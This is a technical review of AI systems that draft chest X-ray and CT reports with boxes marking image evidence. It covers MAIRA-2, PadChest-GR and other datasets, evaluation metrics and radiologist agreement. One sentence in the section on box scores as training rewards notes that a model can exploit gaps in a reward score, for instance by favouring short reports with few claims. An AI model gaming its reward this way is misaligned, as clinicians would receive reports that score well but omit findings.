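# Grounded radiology report generation: linking each stated finding to image evidence, and how far the checks can be trusted

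## Radiology reports, the systems that draft them, and statements the image does not support

A radiology report is a radiologist's written account of an imaging study. Its main body, the Findings section, records what the radiologist observed on the images. Each observation is called a finding. On a chest X-ray, a finding may be fluid around a lung, an enlarged heart, a broken rib or the position of a tube. An Indication section usually comes before the Findings and gives the reason for the examination. An Impression section may follow them, with suspected diagnoses and advice on follow-up. Researchers have for some years built programs that draft the Findings section from the image. In a grounded radiology report, each finding that has a definite place on the image comes with a mark showing where it is, so a reader who doubts "small left pleural effusion" (fluid between the lung and the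 chest wall) knows where to look.

Unlike an ordinary image caption, the Findings section also reports what is absent. *MAIRA-1* (Hyland, Bannur and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient with a newly placed central venous line, whose X-ray may be used to confirm that the insertion did not cause a pneumothorax, a leak of air into the space around the lung. Many findings are also faint, visible only as a slight change in brightness behind overlapping structures. Radiologists also compare earlier X-rays, look at a side view and know something of the patient's history. *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) concludes that much of the content of real reports cannot be inferred from the image. This affects every comparison between a machine's draft and the reference report, which a radiologist wrote for the same study.

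### How a system drafts the findings

The common design joins an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into numbers, to a language model. MAIRA-1, a system from Microsoft researchers, is an example. Its encoder, first trained separately on 838,000 chest X-rays, divides a frontal image of 518 by 518 pixels into 1,369 squares of 14 by 14 pixels and produces a list of numbers for each square. A small four-layer network, the adapter, converts each list into the form the language model uses to represent words. The language model then receives the converted lists, an instruction and, where there is one, the Indication, and writes the Findings section one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

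Hyland and colleagues trained the adapter and the language model on 131,613 studies from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays and reports from a Boston hospital. If the radiologist's text consists of the tokens w₁ to w_T, training lowers the quantity

L = − Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁, image, Indication).

The formula trains the model to give a high probability to each token the radiologist wrote, given the image and the text so far. This rewards true sentences, because a model that can detect an effusion will predict "effusion" better than one that cannot, but it also rewards common sentences. In the MIMIC-CXR test set, only about 2% of the images have a pneumothorax according to their reports, so a model that always writes "no pneumothorax" will seldom be wrong, even if it ignores the image. Every token has the same weight in the sum, so "left" counts no more than "the". When the visual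 signal is weak or the finding is rare, the model can predict the text more easily from patterns in past reports than from the image.

Traces of those habits are easy to find in the output. MAIRA-1 drafts give distances such as a breathing tube ending "5 cm above the carina" (the fork of the windpipe), although, as Hyland and colleagues point out, nobody can measure this accurately without the physical parameters of the image. Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test with its successor, *MAIRA-2*, by training one version without access to the patient's earlier study. That version still compared the image with earlier ones at close to the rate found in the dataset's own reports, about 75%.

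The pull towards stock text can be very strong in computed tomography (CT), where the image is a volume and the datasets are smaller. In *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the chest CT system CT-CHAT gave the same normal report to 28.9% of all test cases, while the most frequent template among the radiologists' reports covered 0.8%. They also tried three image encoders of increasing quality. A simple classifier on top of the encoders improved steadily at detecting disease, from an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, both explained below) of 0.385 to 0.512, but a conventional report generator built on the same encoders stayed between 0.184 and 0.193. The generator did not use disease information that the encoders had captured, which supports their hypothesis that next-word training favours frequent phrases over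 weak visual evidence. These results come from a single CT dataset, and Maye-Lasserre and colleagues expect the problem to be milder in X-rays. The decoding method also affects the text. Parikh, Feragen and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say* that deterministic decoding, with no random choice between words, removes clinical terms, while random sampling restores variety at the risk of new bias.

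### Unsupported statements and omissions

A draft can contain two basic kinds of error. An unsupported statement, which much of the literature calls a hallucination, is a generated sentence that the image does not support, however plausible it sounds. An omission is a finding that is on the image but missing from the draft. A system's tendency to produce common sentences can cause both errors at once. In one example from Hyland and colleagues, the radiologist noted a small area of collapsed lung behind the heart, but MAIRA-1 left it out and wrote that the lungs were clear.

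An invented case keeps the two errors apart.

| Reference report | Generated report |
|---|---|
| Small left pleural effusion (box) | Small left pleural effusion (box) |
| Enlarged heart (box) | Enlarged heart (box) |
| Left rib fracture (box) | Nodule in the right upper lung (box) |
| No pneumothorax | No pneumothorax |

The reference report fully matches the image, which shows a broken rib and no nodule. The generated report therefore contains one omission, the fracture, and one unsupported statement, the nodule. The nodule still has a box, a rectangle marking where on the image a finding is said to be, just as a true finding would.

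Precision and recall measure the two errors separately. Precision is the share of the system's statements that are correct, so unsupported statements lower it. Recall is the share of the statements the system should have made that it did make, so omissions lower it. Counted by sentence, both are three out of four here. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high.

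The choice of errors is realistic. MAIRA-1 had a precision of 69.0% and a recall of 68.6% for pleural effusion, compared with 30.1% and 13.6% for lung lesions, the category that includes nodules, and 37.0% and 18.8% for fractures. Roughly seven in ten of the lung lesions it reported had no counterpart in the radiologist's report. The program that extracted the disease labels from the text makes mistakes, but the gap between pleural effusion and the other two categories is wide.

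It is harder to say how often each error occurs, because the answer depends on the method of counting. Bannur and colleagues had a thoracic radiologist correct 20 MAIRA-2 reports, sentence by sentence. The radiologist accepted 123 of 135 sentences unchanged, and 15 of the 25 corrections were for omissions. On MIMIC-CXR, 52.9% of MAIRA-2's sentences followed from the reference report according to RadFact, a measure in which a language model compares the two texts. These figures are not directly comparable, because the images came from different hospitals and the methods measure different things. A single reader of 20 cases is also weak evidence. RadFact checks sentences against the reference report, which may omit findings that are visible in the image. The more radiologists leave out, the more correct sentences the reference will fail to confirm. In one example from Hyland and colleagues,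 the reference's Findings section stated only that nothing had changed since the last examination. MAIRA-1 described tubes, an enlarged heart and fluid, largely correctly, and got a very poor score.

### Why word overlap and disease labels can miss the nodule

For years researchers mostly scored drafts by the words they share with the reference report. BLEU counts matching runs of words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of each text to get precision and recall. In the invented case, the reference has 11 words, the draft with the false nodule has 14, and 8 match in order. Precision is 8/14, recall is 8/11 and F1 is 0.64. An error-free draft that reads "Minor pleural fluid on the left. Cardiomegaly. Fractured left rib. Pneumothorax is absent." has only four words that match in order,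 so it scores 0.33, about half as much. A copy of the reference that omits only the word "no" scores 0.95, although the omission changes the absence of a pneumothorax into a finding of one.

Newer scores of this family, of which BERTScore is the best known, compare words by meaning, using the numerical representations that a language model assigns to them. BERTScore penalizes paraphrase less than the older scores do, but according to the review *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, it still does not measure factual accuracy and may give high scores to plausible false statements.

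Most studies therefore add a score based on disease labels, as the review *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* describes. A program such as CheXbert labels 14 categories in both reports as present, absent or uncertain, and the score is the F1 over those labels. Many papers also give a version restricted to five common categories: atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), consolidation, oedema and pleural effusion. The generated report in the invented case gets a perfect score on these five, because both reports include an effusion and an enlarged heart but none of the other three. Nodules and fractures are not among the five categories.

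The full list does show the error, provided the labeller reads both sentences correctly. Two labels agree, "lung lesion" is false and "fracture" is missing, so precision and recall are each two thirds. But labels don't record location, so if the radiologist had seen a nodule at the bottom of the left lung, the false sentence about the right upper lung would have counted as correct. Nguyen and colleagues add that the usual label scores leave out the many statements of absence, such as "no pneumothorax", and they propose a separate F1 for negative mentions. Averages also hide large differences between categories. MAIRA-1's mean F1 over the 14 categories was 38.6%, but its scores ranged from 11.9% for widening of the mediastinum, the central compartment of the chest, to 84.5% for tubes and other devices.

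Comparisons with radiologists' judgement support these concerns. The review *Faithful AI in Medicine* cites work by Yu and colleagues in which neither BLEU nor the label F1 agreed with radiologists' ratings of factual accuracy. In *RadEval*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had radiologists mark errors in 624 generated reports, three for each of 208 studies, then computed the rank correlation between each automatic score and the number of clinically significant errors. A useful score should have a negative correlation, rising as errors fall. Over all reports, BLEU and ROUGE had no significant correlation with the error count, and the CheXbert score had a slightly positive one (0.07), so reports with better label scores tended to have marginally more errors.

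Among drafts of the same study, the CheXbert score tracked omissions quite well, with a correlation of −0.50. No score had a statistically significant correlation with false findings, the category that includes the nodule. The best was GREEN, which has a language model list the errors, at −0.08 (interval −0.20 to 0.03). A weak relation is still possible, and RadFact was not among the scores tested. For true findings that a draft put in the wrong place or gave the wrong severity, the best correlations were even weaker, at −0.07 and −0.03, and neither was statistically significant. BLEU also did better when the comparison stayed within a study (−0.15 for all significant errors), so word overlap has some value.

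The label scores are still in use. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* reports both the 14-label and the 5-label scores for its chest X-ray system, Janus-Pro-CXR, along with five radiologists' judgments of 300 cases.

### What a box adds, and what it leaves open

Boxes show where a finding is, which labels do not. Researchers commonly compare two boxes using intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. If one of two identical boxes is shifted sideways by half its width, their IoU falls to one third, which is lower than most people would guess by eye.

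Developers can also use scores of this kind as rewards in training. A program scores each finished output, and training then makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Hyland and colleagues mention earlier systems whose developers rewarded the presence of specific findings or logical consistency with the reference, and they consider the dependence on programs such as CheXbert a drawback. The model can exploit gaps in the score. For instance, a reward for precision alone favours short reports with few risky claims.

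A method that links findings to regions may still miss the error when a report describes a nodule that the image does not show. The false sentence can come with a correctly formatted box in a place where nodules do occur. A radiologist who looks there will see normal lung. An automatic check has to establish the same thing from the reference report or the image, but it may confirm only that the sentence and its box are consistent with each other.

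A system might also pass such checks while ignoring the image. Results from models that answer questions about X-rays give reason to suspect this. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested models on 452 yes-or-no questions about findings that radiologists had boxed on the X-ray. A language model that received only the text of the question got 91.8% right, 4.5 percentage points more than Gemma-4-26B, the most accurate of the image-reading models on their full question set. Every one of those findings was present, so answering "yes" throughout would have scored 100%. On questions that did require the image, Gemma-4-26B beat the text-only model by 10.4 points in balanced accuracy, a measure on which a constant answer gets 50%. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which the model gets a question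 such as what type of fracture is visible on the X-ray, with no X-ray attached. Any reply that neither mentions the missing image nor expresses uncertainty counts against the model. A report generator also has to write whole sentences and place boxes, which is harder to do from patterns in text alone, but whether this is hard enough to force it to use the image is an open question.

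## What a grounded report is, and the annotated data behind it

Bannur and colleagues presented grounded reporting as a new task when they introduced MAIRA-2. They define a grounded report as a list of sentences from the Findings section. Each sentence describes at most one observation and has zero or more image regions marking where the observation is. A region should be as specific as possible while still containing the finding. They use boxes for regions, partly because other chest X-ray datasets do and partly because a box takes less work to draw than an exact outline.

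One finding can need several boxes. "Bilateral pleural effusions" needs two, one for each side of the chest. Many sentences need none. "No pneumothorax" reports an absence, "the lungs are clear" describes normal anatomy, and "diffuse opacity" describes an abnormality with no definite location. In the invented case above, the first three sentences of each report can be grounded, but "No pneumothorax" cannot. A missing box can therefore be correct, and a system has to determine whether each sentence needs one.

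An older task, phrase grounding, leaves that decision out. Someone supplies a phrase such as "left retrocardiac opacity" (a shadow behind the left side of the heart), and the system returns the region it refers to, usually assuming that the phrase is true. MAIRA-2 can also do this task, but its instructions are to repeat the phrase with boxes for every place where the finding can be seen, and they don't cover findings that are absent from the image. Given the phrase "nodule in the right upper lung" and the X-ray from the invented case, a system trained this way would probably box a patch of normal lung. A good phrase-grounding score is evidence that a system can locate findings that are present, but not that it would have left out the false sentence.

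### From a narrative report to boxed sentences

Radiologists seldom write one finding per sentence. To turn ordinary reports into training data, Bannur and colleagues first had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, split them into sentences that each describe a single finding. For example, a sentence that rules out consolidation, effusion and pneumothorax becomes three sentences. They also told GPT-4 to leave out recommendations, remarks on the technical quality of the X-ray and speculation about the diagnosis. They kept mentions of change, such as an effusion that has grown, because a reader can see the change by comparing two X-rays.

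Experts then sort the sentences and draw the boxes, following a written protocol that has rules for many ambiguous cases. A "borderline" heart is a finding, but a heart at the "upper limits of normal" generally is not. Degenerative changes count as findings even if they are normal for the patient's age, and so do healing fractures, but not healed ones. If a box would cover half the image or more, the location is too general to mark. Several lesions crowded into one lobe of the lung may share a box, while scattered ones should each have their own.

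The protocol has a special rule for resolved findings. If the report says an effusion has resolved and the earlier X-ray is available, the annotator boxes the effusion on the earlier image and the corresponding area on the current one. The box on the current image correctly contains no effusion, so an automatic check that looked for fluid inside it would reject a true sentence.

### The chest X-ray datasets

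Bannur and colleagues applied this protocol to part of a private collection from several US hospitals to create GR-Bench. GR-1, a larger set from the same collection, was annotated under slightly different guidelines, and neither set is public.

*PadChest-GR* (Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues, 2024) is a public dataset built from X-rays and Spanish reports from the University Hospital Sant Joan d'Alacant in Spain. Radiologists had already labelled the abnormalities in these reports. GPT-4 wrote one Spanish sentence for each label, with an English translation, and picked out the statements of absence in a separate pass. Fourteen radiologists from the hospital, nine senior and five junior, then checked and annotated the studies. Two of them reviewed each study and rejected it if the image or report was poor, if the list of findings was incomplete, or if a finding could only be judged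 from a side view. A panel of three senior radiologists decided the 989 cases where the two disagreed. Of the 4,000 abnormal studies initially selected, 3,099 remained. Two radiologists then independently drew boxes around each positive finding, meaning an abnormality the report describes as present.

PadChest-GR has 7,037 positive and 3,422 negative sentences, including those from normal studies. Most reports with a negative sentence have only one, typically a general statement that there are no other significant findings. The radiologists drew boxes only for positive findings, although Microsoft's *PadChest-GR*, which announces the dataset's publication in the journal *NEJM AI*, describes boxes for both positive and negative ones.

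The selection makes the dataset cleaner than routine practice, and some findings are scarce. Vertebral fractures, which are easier to judge from the side, appear in three images and have no boxes. Pneumothorax appears in ten images and has eight boxes. The test set holds a fifth of the studies, so it probably contains only a couple of pneumothorax cases, and a PadChest-GR score is almost no help in judging whether a system can locate one.

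MS-CXR is an earlier dataset for phrase grounding. *Making the Most of Text Semantics to Improve Biomedical Vision–Language Processing* (2022) introduced it because a model can classify whole images accurately for the wrong reason, such as by associating chest tubes with pneumothorax. The phrases come from real reports and dictations for MIMIC-CXR images and cover eight findings in roughly equal numbers. Two radiologists verified or drew the boxes and rejected studies that had no correct phrase. The dataset also excludes phrases that describe several abnormalities in separate parts of the lungs. The remaining phrases are true and well defined, so they suit a test of localization but cannot show how a system handles a false phrase.

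Chest ImaGenome is far larger because it was built almost entirely by software. In *Chest ImaGenome Dataset for Clinical Reasoning*, Wu, Agu and colleagues (2021) used one program to place boxes around parts of the chest, such as the right upper lung, and another to extract findings from the MIMIC-CXR reports and assign them to those parts. Only the anatomy has boxes, so a small nodule in the right upper lung is linked to a box around that whole part of the lung. For a reference set of 500 patients, clinicians validated and corrected the automatic output. This takes less time than annotating from scratch, but it may leave the reference set closer to the automatic output than an independent annotation would be.

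| Dataset | Size | What a box marks | Who placed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR-Bench | 8,580 training and 1,231 test samples | A finding | Experts |
| GR-1 | 60,463 training samples | A finding, with fewer and larger boxes | Annotators under different guidelines |
| PadChest-GR | 4,555 studies | A finding | 14 radiologists, two per finding |
| MS-CXR | 1,153 image–phrase pairs | A finding named in a given phrase | Two radiologists |
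| Chest ImaGenome | 242,072 images | One of 29 anatomical locations | A program |

### Boxes as a convention

The difference between GR-1 and GR-Bench is greatest for findings on both sides of the chest. Suppose there is an effusion at the base of each lung, each 20% of the image wide and 15% high, with a gap of 30% of the image width between them. One annotator draws two boxes, which together cover 6% of the image. Another draws a single box across both effusions, which covers 10.5%. The two annotations have an IoU of only 0.57, although both annotators saw the same fluid and neither made a mistake.

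This affects the evaluation of MAIRA-2. About 84% of the model's grounded training examples came from GR-1, but Bannur and colleagues tested it on GR-Bench and PadChest-GR. A model trained on that mixture may well draw boxes that are too large by GR-Bench's standard.

Conventions also determine whether a sentence has a box. Under the MAIRA-2 protocol, an artificial heart valve or a correctly placed tube is not a finding and gets no box, whereas the radiologists who annotated PadChest-GR boxed valves, pacemakers, feeding tubes and central lines. A box around a long tube has to span its full length and width, so most of the area inside it is not tube. The categories are also broader than their names suggest. For example, the "nodule" group, which Coelho de Castro and colleagues used to balance the sample, includes nipple shadows and pseudonodules, which are spots that look like nodules but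 aren't.

In Chest ImaGenome, it is uncertain which regions belong to a statement. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* that 85.2% of the region sets in the dataset's training data contain two or more regions. Some of the overlap can come from the automatic labelling, which may link a statement to both the lower part of a lung and the whole lung. Yang and colleagues remove the broader region in such cases before training their own system. But they point out that even in the hand-annotated PadChest-GR, a sentence with a single finding can correspond to several regions. A method that allows only one region per sentence will therefore be wrong about some findings, however good the labels are.

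### How far radiologists agree

Coelho de Castro and colleagues released both radiologists' boxes for PadChest-GR, so agreement between the radiologists can be measured directly. For the 5,242 findings with two sets of boxes, the median IoU between the sets was 0.530. Two boxes of the same size have that IoU if one is shifted sideways by about 31% of its width. Some of the disagreement comes from drawing style. For nodules and widespread lung patterns, radiologists sometimes drew many small boxes and sometimes one large box around the whole area.

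The median probably overstates the agreement because it leaves out findings with only one set of boxes. Nearly 1,000 of the about 6,200 findings with boxes have no second set, apparently because only one of the two radiologists drew anything. However, agreement might be better at a clinical workstation. The radiologists could not adjust the brightness or contrast, many of the images were scans of film, and the files had a reduced range of greys.

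To give each finding a single answer, Coelho de Castro and colleagues used a fixed series of rules to choose an "official" set of boxes from the two radiologists' sets. They chose a set with boxes over an empty one. If at least 80% of one set's area lay inside the other, they chose the enclosed set as the more precise. After that, they preferred a senior radiologist's set, then the set with more boxes, then the one with the smaller area. For the last 436 findings, 7% of those with any boxes, they chose at random. These rules are reasonable, but they favour drawing a box over leaving it out and, at several steps, smaller boxes over larger ones. The 11.7% of positive findings with no official box are those for which neither radiologist drew one. Many of these are diffuse or affect the whole chest, such as loss of bone density.

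A box score therefore has to be read against human agreement. Yang and colleagues, for example, accept a region as correctly located if its IoU is at least 0.5. With a median of 0.530, a second radiologist would probably miss that mark on not much less than half of the findings. MAIRA-2's mean IoU of 0.55 on the phrases in MS-CXR looks mediocre in isolation, but it is close to the agreement between the two radiologists in PadChest-GR. (The comparison is rough, as the images differ and one figure is a mean and the other a median.)

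Scores well above that level would also be hard to interpret on their own. A system might agree with the official boxes more closely than a second radiologist does because it averages out the quirks of individual annotators, which would be a real gain, or because it has learned the dataset's preference for small boxes.

### CT, MRI and automatic labels at scale

A CT scan is a stack of slices, so a region has to be marked in three dimensions, usually with a mask that labels every small cube of the scan inside it. This is slow work for an expert, so the largest datasets mark organs instead of findings. *RadGenome-Chest CT* (2024) covers 25,692 chest scans and links each sentence of a report to an anatomical region that a program outlined. People checked only the reports and questions in its validation set.

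ReXGroundingCT marks the findings themselves. It draws on the same public collection of scans and reports, CT-RATE, and *VoxTell* (2025) describes it as manually annotated. According to *Decouple and Reason* (2026), it contains 3,142 chest scans and 8,028 text-mask pairs. Board-certified radiologists annotated the validation and test sets, but these have only 50 and 100 cases, respectively. About 21% of the findings are non-focal, meaning not confined to one spot. The X-ray protocols would have left some of these without a box.

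The standard for a match is also much looser than on X-rays. *Decouple and Reason* reports how many findings reach a Dice score of 0.1. Dice is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes, and a score of 0.1 corresponds to an IoU of about 0.05. Some leniency is justified because the same relative shift reduces overlap more in three dimensions. A square shifted by a fifth of its width in both directions has an IoU of 0.47 with the original, while a cube shifted by the same fraction in all three has an IoU of 0.34. Still, two masks that barely overlap may count as a match.

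Annotated findings are even scarcer outside the chest. *Scaling 3D Visual Grounding in Abdominal CT* (2026) uses marks that radiologists routinely leave on single slices. A language model extracts the findings from the reports, and the exam's metadata helps match them to the marks. A separate program, SAM2CT, can expand a flat mark into a three-dimensional region. On the accompanying test set, LocusBench, none of the existing systems located abdominal findings well, while LocusCT, trained on the routine marks, performed strongly on scans from both cancer care and emergency departments. The labels are less exact than careful outlines, but each is based on a radiologist's mark.

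In *Scalable Training of Spatially Grounded 2D Vision–Language Models for Radiology*, Salcan, Ging and colleagues (2026) built a dataset, RefRad2D, without hand-drawn regions. It pairs 1.2 million CT and MRI images with text from a German university hospital. For 236,157 of these pairs, a language model found the anatomical terms in the text and a segmentation program outlined the matching structures on the image. If an image contains several structures of one type, such as lymph nodes, a single box covers them all.

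One of their examples shows why this choice of label matters. The reference text describes a round lesion of about 6 mm in the lower lobe of the left lung. The system's text is similar, and its box has an IoU of 0.95 with the reference box. Salcan and colleagues present this as accurately localizing the lesion. But their labels cover only anatomical structures, a limitation they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper, so the box presumably outlines the lobe. If so, the system could reach an IoU of 0.95 without locating the lesion within the lobe.

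*RadSight* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) combined both kinds of label in a training corpus of 8.37 million samples. For chest X-rays, it used PadChest-GR, MS-CXR and two other datasets with boxes. For CT, it used organ masks produced by a program and existing annotations of lesions and nodules. A box in this corpus may surround a nodule or an entire organ. The localization task names the structure or disease to find, so the model can in principle learn to treat the two differently. However, an average score over both would hide a weakness on small lesions.

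## Three ways to attach a region to a sentence

Developers attach regions to sentences in three ways. One model can write both the text and the boxes, a separate model can add boxes to a finished report, or the system can choose the regions first and write the text from them. The most important difference is whether the system chooses the region before or after it writes the sentence. If it chooses the region first, what the image shows there can affect the wording, but a box added afterward cannot have influenced the sentence. The order also determines whether the system has a step where it could drop a false sentence, such as the one about the nodule in the invented case.

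### One model for the text and the boxes

MAIRA-2 writes sentences and boxes in one sequence, with each sentence before its boxes. It has the same basic design as MAIRA-1. Training updates the adapter and the language model, which has about 7 billion parameters, but not the image encoder. Each image becomes 1,369 visual tokens, so a study with the maximum of three images (the current frontal view, a side view and an earlier frontal view) takes 4,107. The earlier report and sections such as the Indication add more tokens.

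A language model can only output tokens, so Bannur and colleagues created tokens for positions. They laid a grid of 100 by 100 over the image and added 100 tokens for horizontal positions and another 100 for vertical ones. Four of these tokens define a box, two for its top-left corner and two for its bottom-right corner. Without the marker tokens that enclose the box and the whole finding, the output for the false nodule might read:

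Nodule in the right upper lung. x22 y18 x30 y26

This box runs from 22% to 30% of the image's width and from 18% to 26% of its height. It is on the left of the image because a frontal X-ray shows the patient's right side there. A finding in two places gets a second group of four tokens, and a sentence such as "No pneumothorax" gets none. Each grid step is about five pixels, so rounding matters little except for very small findings.

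Earlier general-purpose models wrote positions differently. Kosmos-2 has one token for every point on the grid, which would mean 10,000 tokens here, while UniTAB uses the same tokens for both axes. Bannur and colleagues gave each axis its own tokens to help the model learn positions in two dimensions. But they still trained the model to predict coordinates as if they were words, so the loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. If the correct token is x22, a model that strongly favours x23 can have as high a loss as one that strongly favours x90, even though the x23 box would be almost perfect.

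About 86% of the 510,848 training examples were ordinary Findings sections without boxes, and 14% were grounded reports. The remaining 817 (0.2%) were phrases from MS-CXR for the model to locate. The prompt specifies which of the three tasks to do. For a grounded report, it calls for boxes on the current frontal image only, even when the model also receives a side view. The model therefore cannot properly mark a finding that is visible only from the side.

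When the model writes the word "nodule", it has access to the images, the accompanying text and everything it has written so far, including the boxes of earlier sentences. It does not yet have the box for this sentence. For a single finding, the probability of the output splits into two factors:

p(sentence, box | image) = p(sentence | image) × p(box | sentence, image).

The second factor may be low because no place on the image fits the sentence well, but by then MAIRA-2 has already written the sentence and has no step for deleting it. At most it can leave out the box, and its training makes that unlikely for nodules, because training sentences about nodules normally came with a box. Training on boxes can still improve the text indirectly, since the same weights produce both.

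The scores are consistent with this. On GR-Bench, 68.8% of MAIRA-2's boxed sentences with correct text also had a matching box, but only 33.5% of all its boxed sentences were right in both text and location. Dividing the second figure by the first implies that the reference report confirmed the text of only about half of the boxed sentences, compared with over 70% of all sentences, boxed or not. Boxed sentences were less reliable because most sentences without boxes describe normal anatomy or rule something out, which is easier to get right. A box from MAIRA-2 is therefore no sign that a sentence is more likely to be true.

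#### A second look before the report

A model that writes its own boxes can also place one partway through its reasoning and then examine that part of the image more closely. ARIVE, which Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) present in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation*, writes several hundred words of reasoning before the report. Whenever the reasoning includes a box, a program crops that region from the X-ray, a separate visual module encodes the crop, and the program inserts the result into the model's input, so all the text that follows can depend on the closer view. The boxes mark the 29 anatomical regions of Chest ImaGenome, so a box can cover the right upper lung but does not outline a nodule.

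Huang and colleagues built the training examples in the opposite order. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, first rewrote 159,416 MIMIC-CXR reports as step-by-step readings that go from devices and airway through the lungs and heart to the bones. It then inserted boxes at clinically significant steps if the original report mentioned the region and Chest ImaGenome had a box for it. The average example has about 400 words of reasoning and almost six boxes. Because the findings came from finished reports and the boxes were added later, a model trained on these texts may learn what reports usually say about a region and write that after each crop, whatever the crop shows. Huang and colleagues caution that the reasoning texts do not faithfully reconstruct how radiologists think.

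The crops seem to help. On 142 abnormal studies with manually annotated regions, Huang and colleagues compared a version of the model trained on reasoning with crops to one trained on reasoning in text alone. The crops raised the mean F1 over the 14 disease labels from 0.310 to 0.413 in the reasoning and from 0.374 to 0.411 in the final report. On the larger MIMIC-CXR test set, they raised the GREEN score only from 0.314 to 0.320, and a version trained to write the report directly, without reasoning, scored 0.335. ARIVE scored higher than that, at 0.360, only after another round of training with rewards.

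With this design, ARIVE could flag a possible nodule, check the right upper lung, find nothing and leave the false nodule out of the report. But it may not check that region. The upper, middle and apical (topmost) lung zones together account for only about 2.8% of the training boxes. ARIVE's F1 for selecting the right upper zone was 0.226, whereas it selected the whole right lung far more reliably.

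Selecting the right region does not guarantee a correct finding. In one case that Huang and colleagues describe, ARIVE selected the heart region, described the heart as mildly enlarged and repeated this in its report, but the radiologist's report did not mention an enlarged heart. For 100 other cases, they used a language model to check whether 449 findings that ARIVE's reasoning described as present or possible appeared in the final reports. Of these, 412 appeared in full, 14 in altered form and 23 not at all. The count does not show whether ARIVE dropped the false findings, and eight of the 23 it dropped were about devices.

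### A separate locator for a finished report

Another option is to leave the report generator as it is and have a second model add the boxes. The simplest locators return exactly one box for any phrase. In *Anatomical Grounding Pre-training for Medical Phrase Grounding*, Zhang, Chandra and Nicolson (2025) trained such a locator, AGPT, first to find parts of the chest by name and then to locate the findings in MS-CXR. Returning one box works reasonably well if the phrase is true and refers to one place, but AGPT would also draw a box for "No pneumothorax".

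The same researchers removed this restriction in MedGrounder (*Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding*, Zhang, Chandra and Nicolson, 2025). MedGrounder takes an X-ray and one sentence from the report, encodes each separately and combines the results. Five slots then each produce a box and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A program discards boxes that score below 0.8 and merges any remaining boxes that overlap, so a sentence can end up with anywhere from zero to five boxes.

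Since any slot can produce any box, training has to decide which slot should learn from which reference box. It chooses the pairing with the lowest total cost. The cost of pairing a slot that has confidence c and box b̂ with a reference box b is

−c + 5 · ‖b̂ − b‖₁ + 2 · (1 − GIoU(b̂, b)).

The middle term adds up the differences between the coordinates. GIoU is a variant of IoU that also distinguishes between boxes that narrowly miss each other and boxes that are far apart. A near miss is therefore penalized less than a distant one, unlike with MAIRA-2's coordinate tokens. Training then raises the confidence of the slots with a partner and improves their boxes, while lowering the confidence of the others. If a sentence has no reference box, training lowers the confidence of all five slots, which is how MedGrounder learns to abstain, or return no box.

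The quality of the training data strongly affected how often the model drew boxes where none belonged. Chest ImaGenome links even sentences such as "There is no pleural effusion" to boxes around the anatomy. Zhang and colleagues removed the boxes from normal and negated sentences and had a language model keep only the most specific regions for the rest, which reduced the number of boxes from 2.4 million to about 427,000. A version trained on the original data drew a box for every PadChest-GR sentence that should have none. A version trained on the cleaned data correctly drew no box for 86.5% of these sentences. Further training on the radiologists' boxes raised this to about 90%, close to MAIRA-2's 91%.

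A system can tell from the wording alone that many sentences, such as statements of absence, should have no box. But a false "Nodule in the right upper lung" is worded just like a true one. The training and test data pair sentences with the X-rays they were written about, so they hardly ever pair such a sentence with an image that lacks the finding. The 90% is therefore good evidence that MedGrounder can handle "No pneumothorax", but it is not evidence that MedGrounder would abstain when a sentence describes a nodule that is not in the image.

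Even if MedGrounder did abstain, the sentence would stay in the report. The pipeline treats every sentence without a confident box as having no location on the image, so it would handle the sentence about the nodule the same way as "No pneumothorax". A rule that alerted the radiologist to any nodule without a confident box would also flag many true nodules, because MedGrounder tends to respond to nodules and rib fractures with several low-confidence boxes. It does best on findings that coincide with a part of the anatomy. In MS-CXR, it found the exact set of boxes for every phrase about an enlarged heart, but for only 16.7% of those about lung opacity.

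Zhang and colleagues used RadFact to compare this approach with MAIRA-2 on PadChest-GR. Spatial F1 covers all boxed sentences, while grounding F1 covers only those whose text is correct.

| Source of text | Source of boxes | Test cases | Grounding F1 (%) | Spatial F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-2 | MAIRA-2 | 915 | 77.63 | 27.92 |
| MAIRA-2 | MedGrounder | 915 | 75.41 | 28.17 |
| MAIRA-2 | MAIRA-2 | 38 | 89.89 | 52.03 |
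| MAIRA-2 | MedGrounder | 38 | 95.45 | 53.52 |
| CXRMate-RRG24 | MedGrounder | 38 | 97.14 | 41.58 |

On the full test set, the two sources of boxes perform almost equally well. MedGrounder is a quarter of a point ahead in spatial F1 and two points behind in grounding F1. It is also much smaller, with 155 million parameters against 6.9 billion for MAIRA-2, and was trained on about a ninth as many hand-annotated phrases. For PadChest-GR sentences with several boxes, MedGrounder got the exact set right 24.5% of the time, compared with 14.9% for MAIRA-2. However, being free to choose the number of boxes makes it less accurate on sentences with one box. It was right on 47.6% of these, compared with 54.4% for a locator that always returns one box.

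In the last row of the table, the reports by CXRMate-RRG24, another report generator, have the highest grounding F1 and the lowest spatial F1. This row covers only 38 cases because CXRMate-RRG24 had seen the other test cases in training. MedGrounder placed the boxes almost perfectly for correct sentences, but too many sentences were wrong. Reporting a nodule that isn't there does not lower grounding F1, because the score leaves out findings whose text is wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the quality of the text is the main limit on spatial F1.

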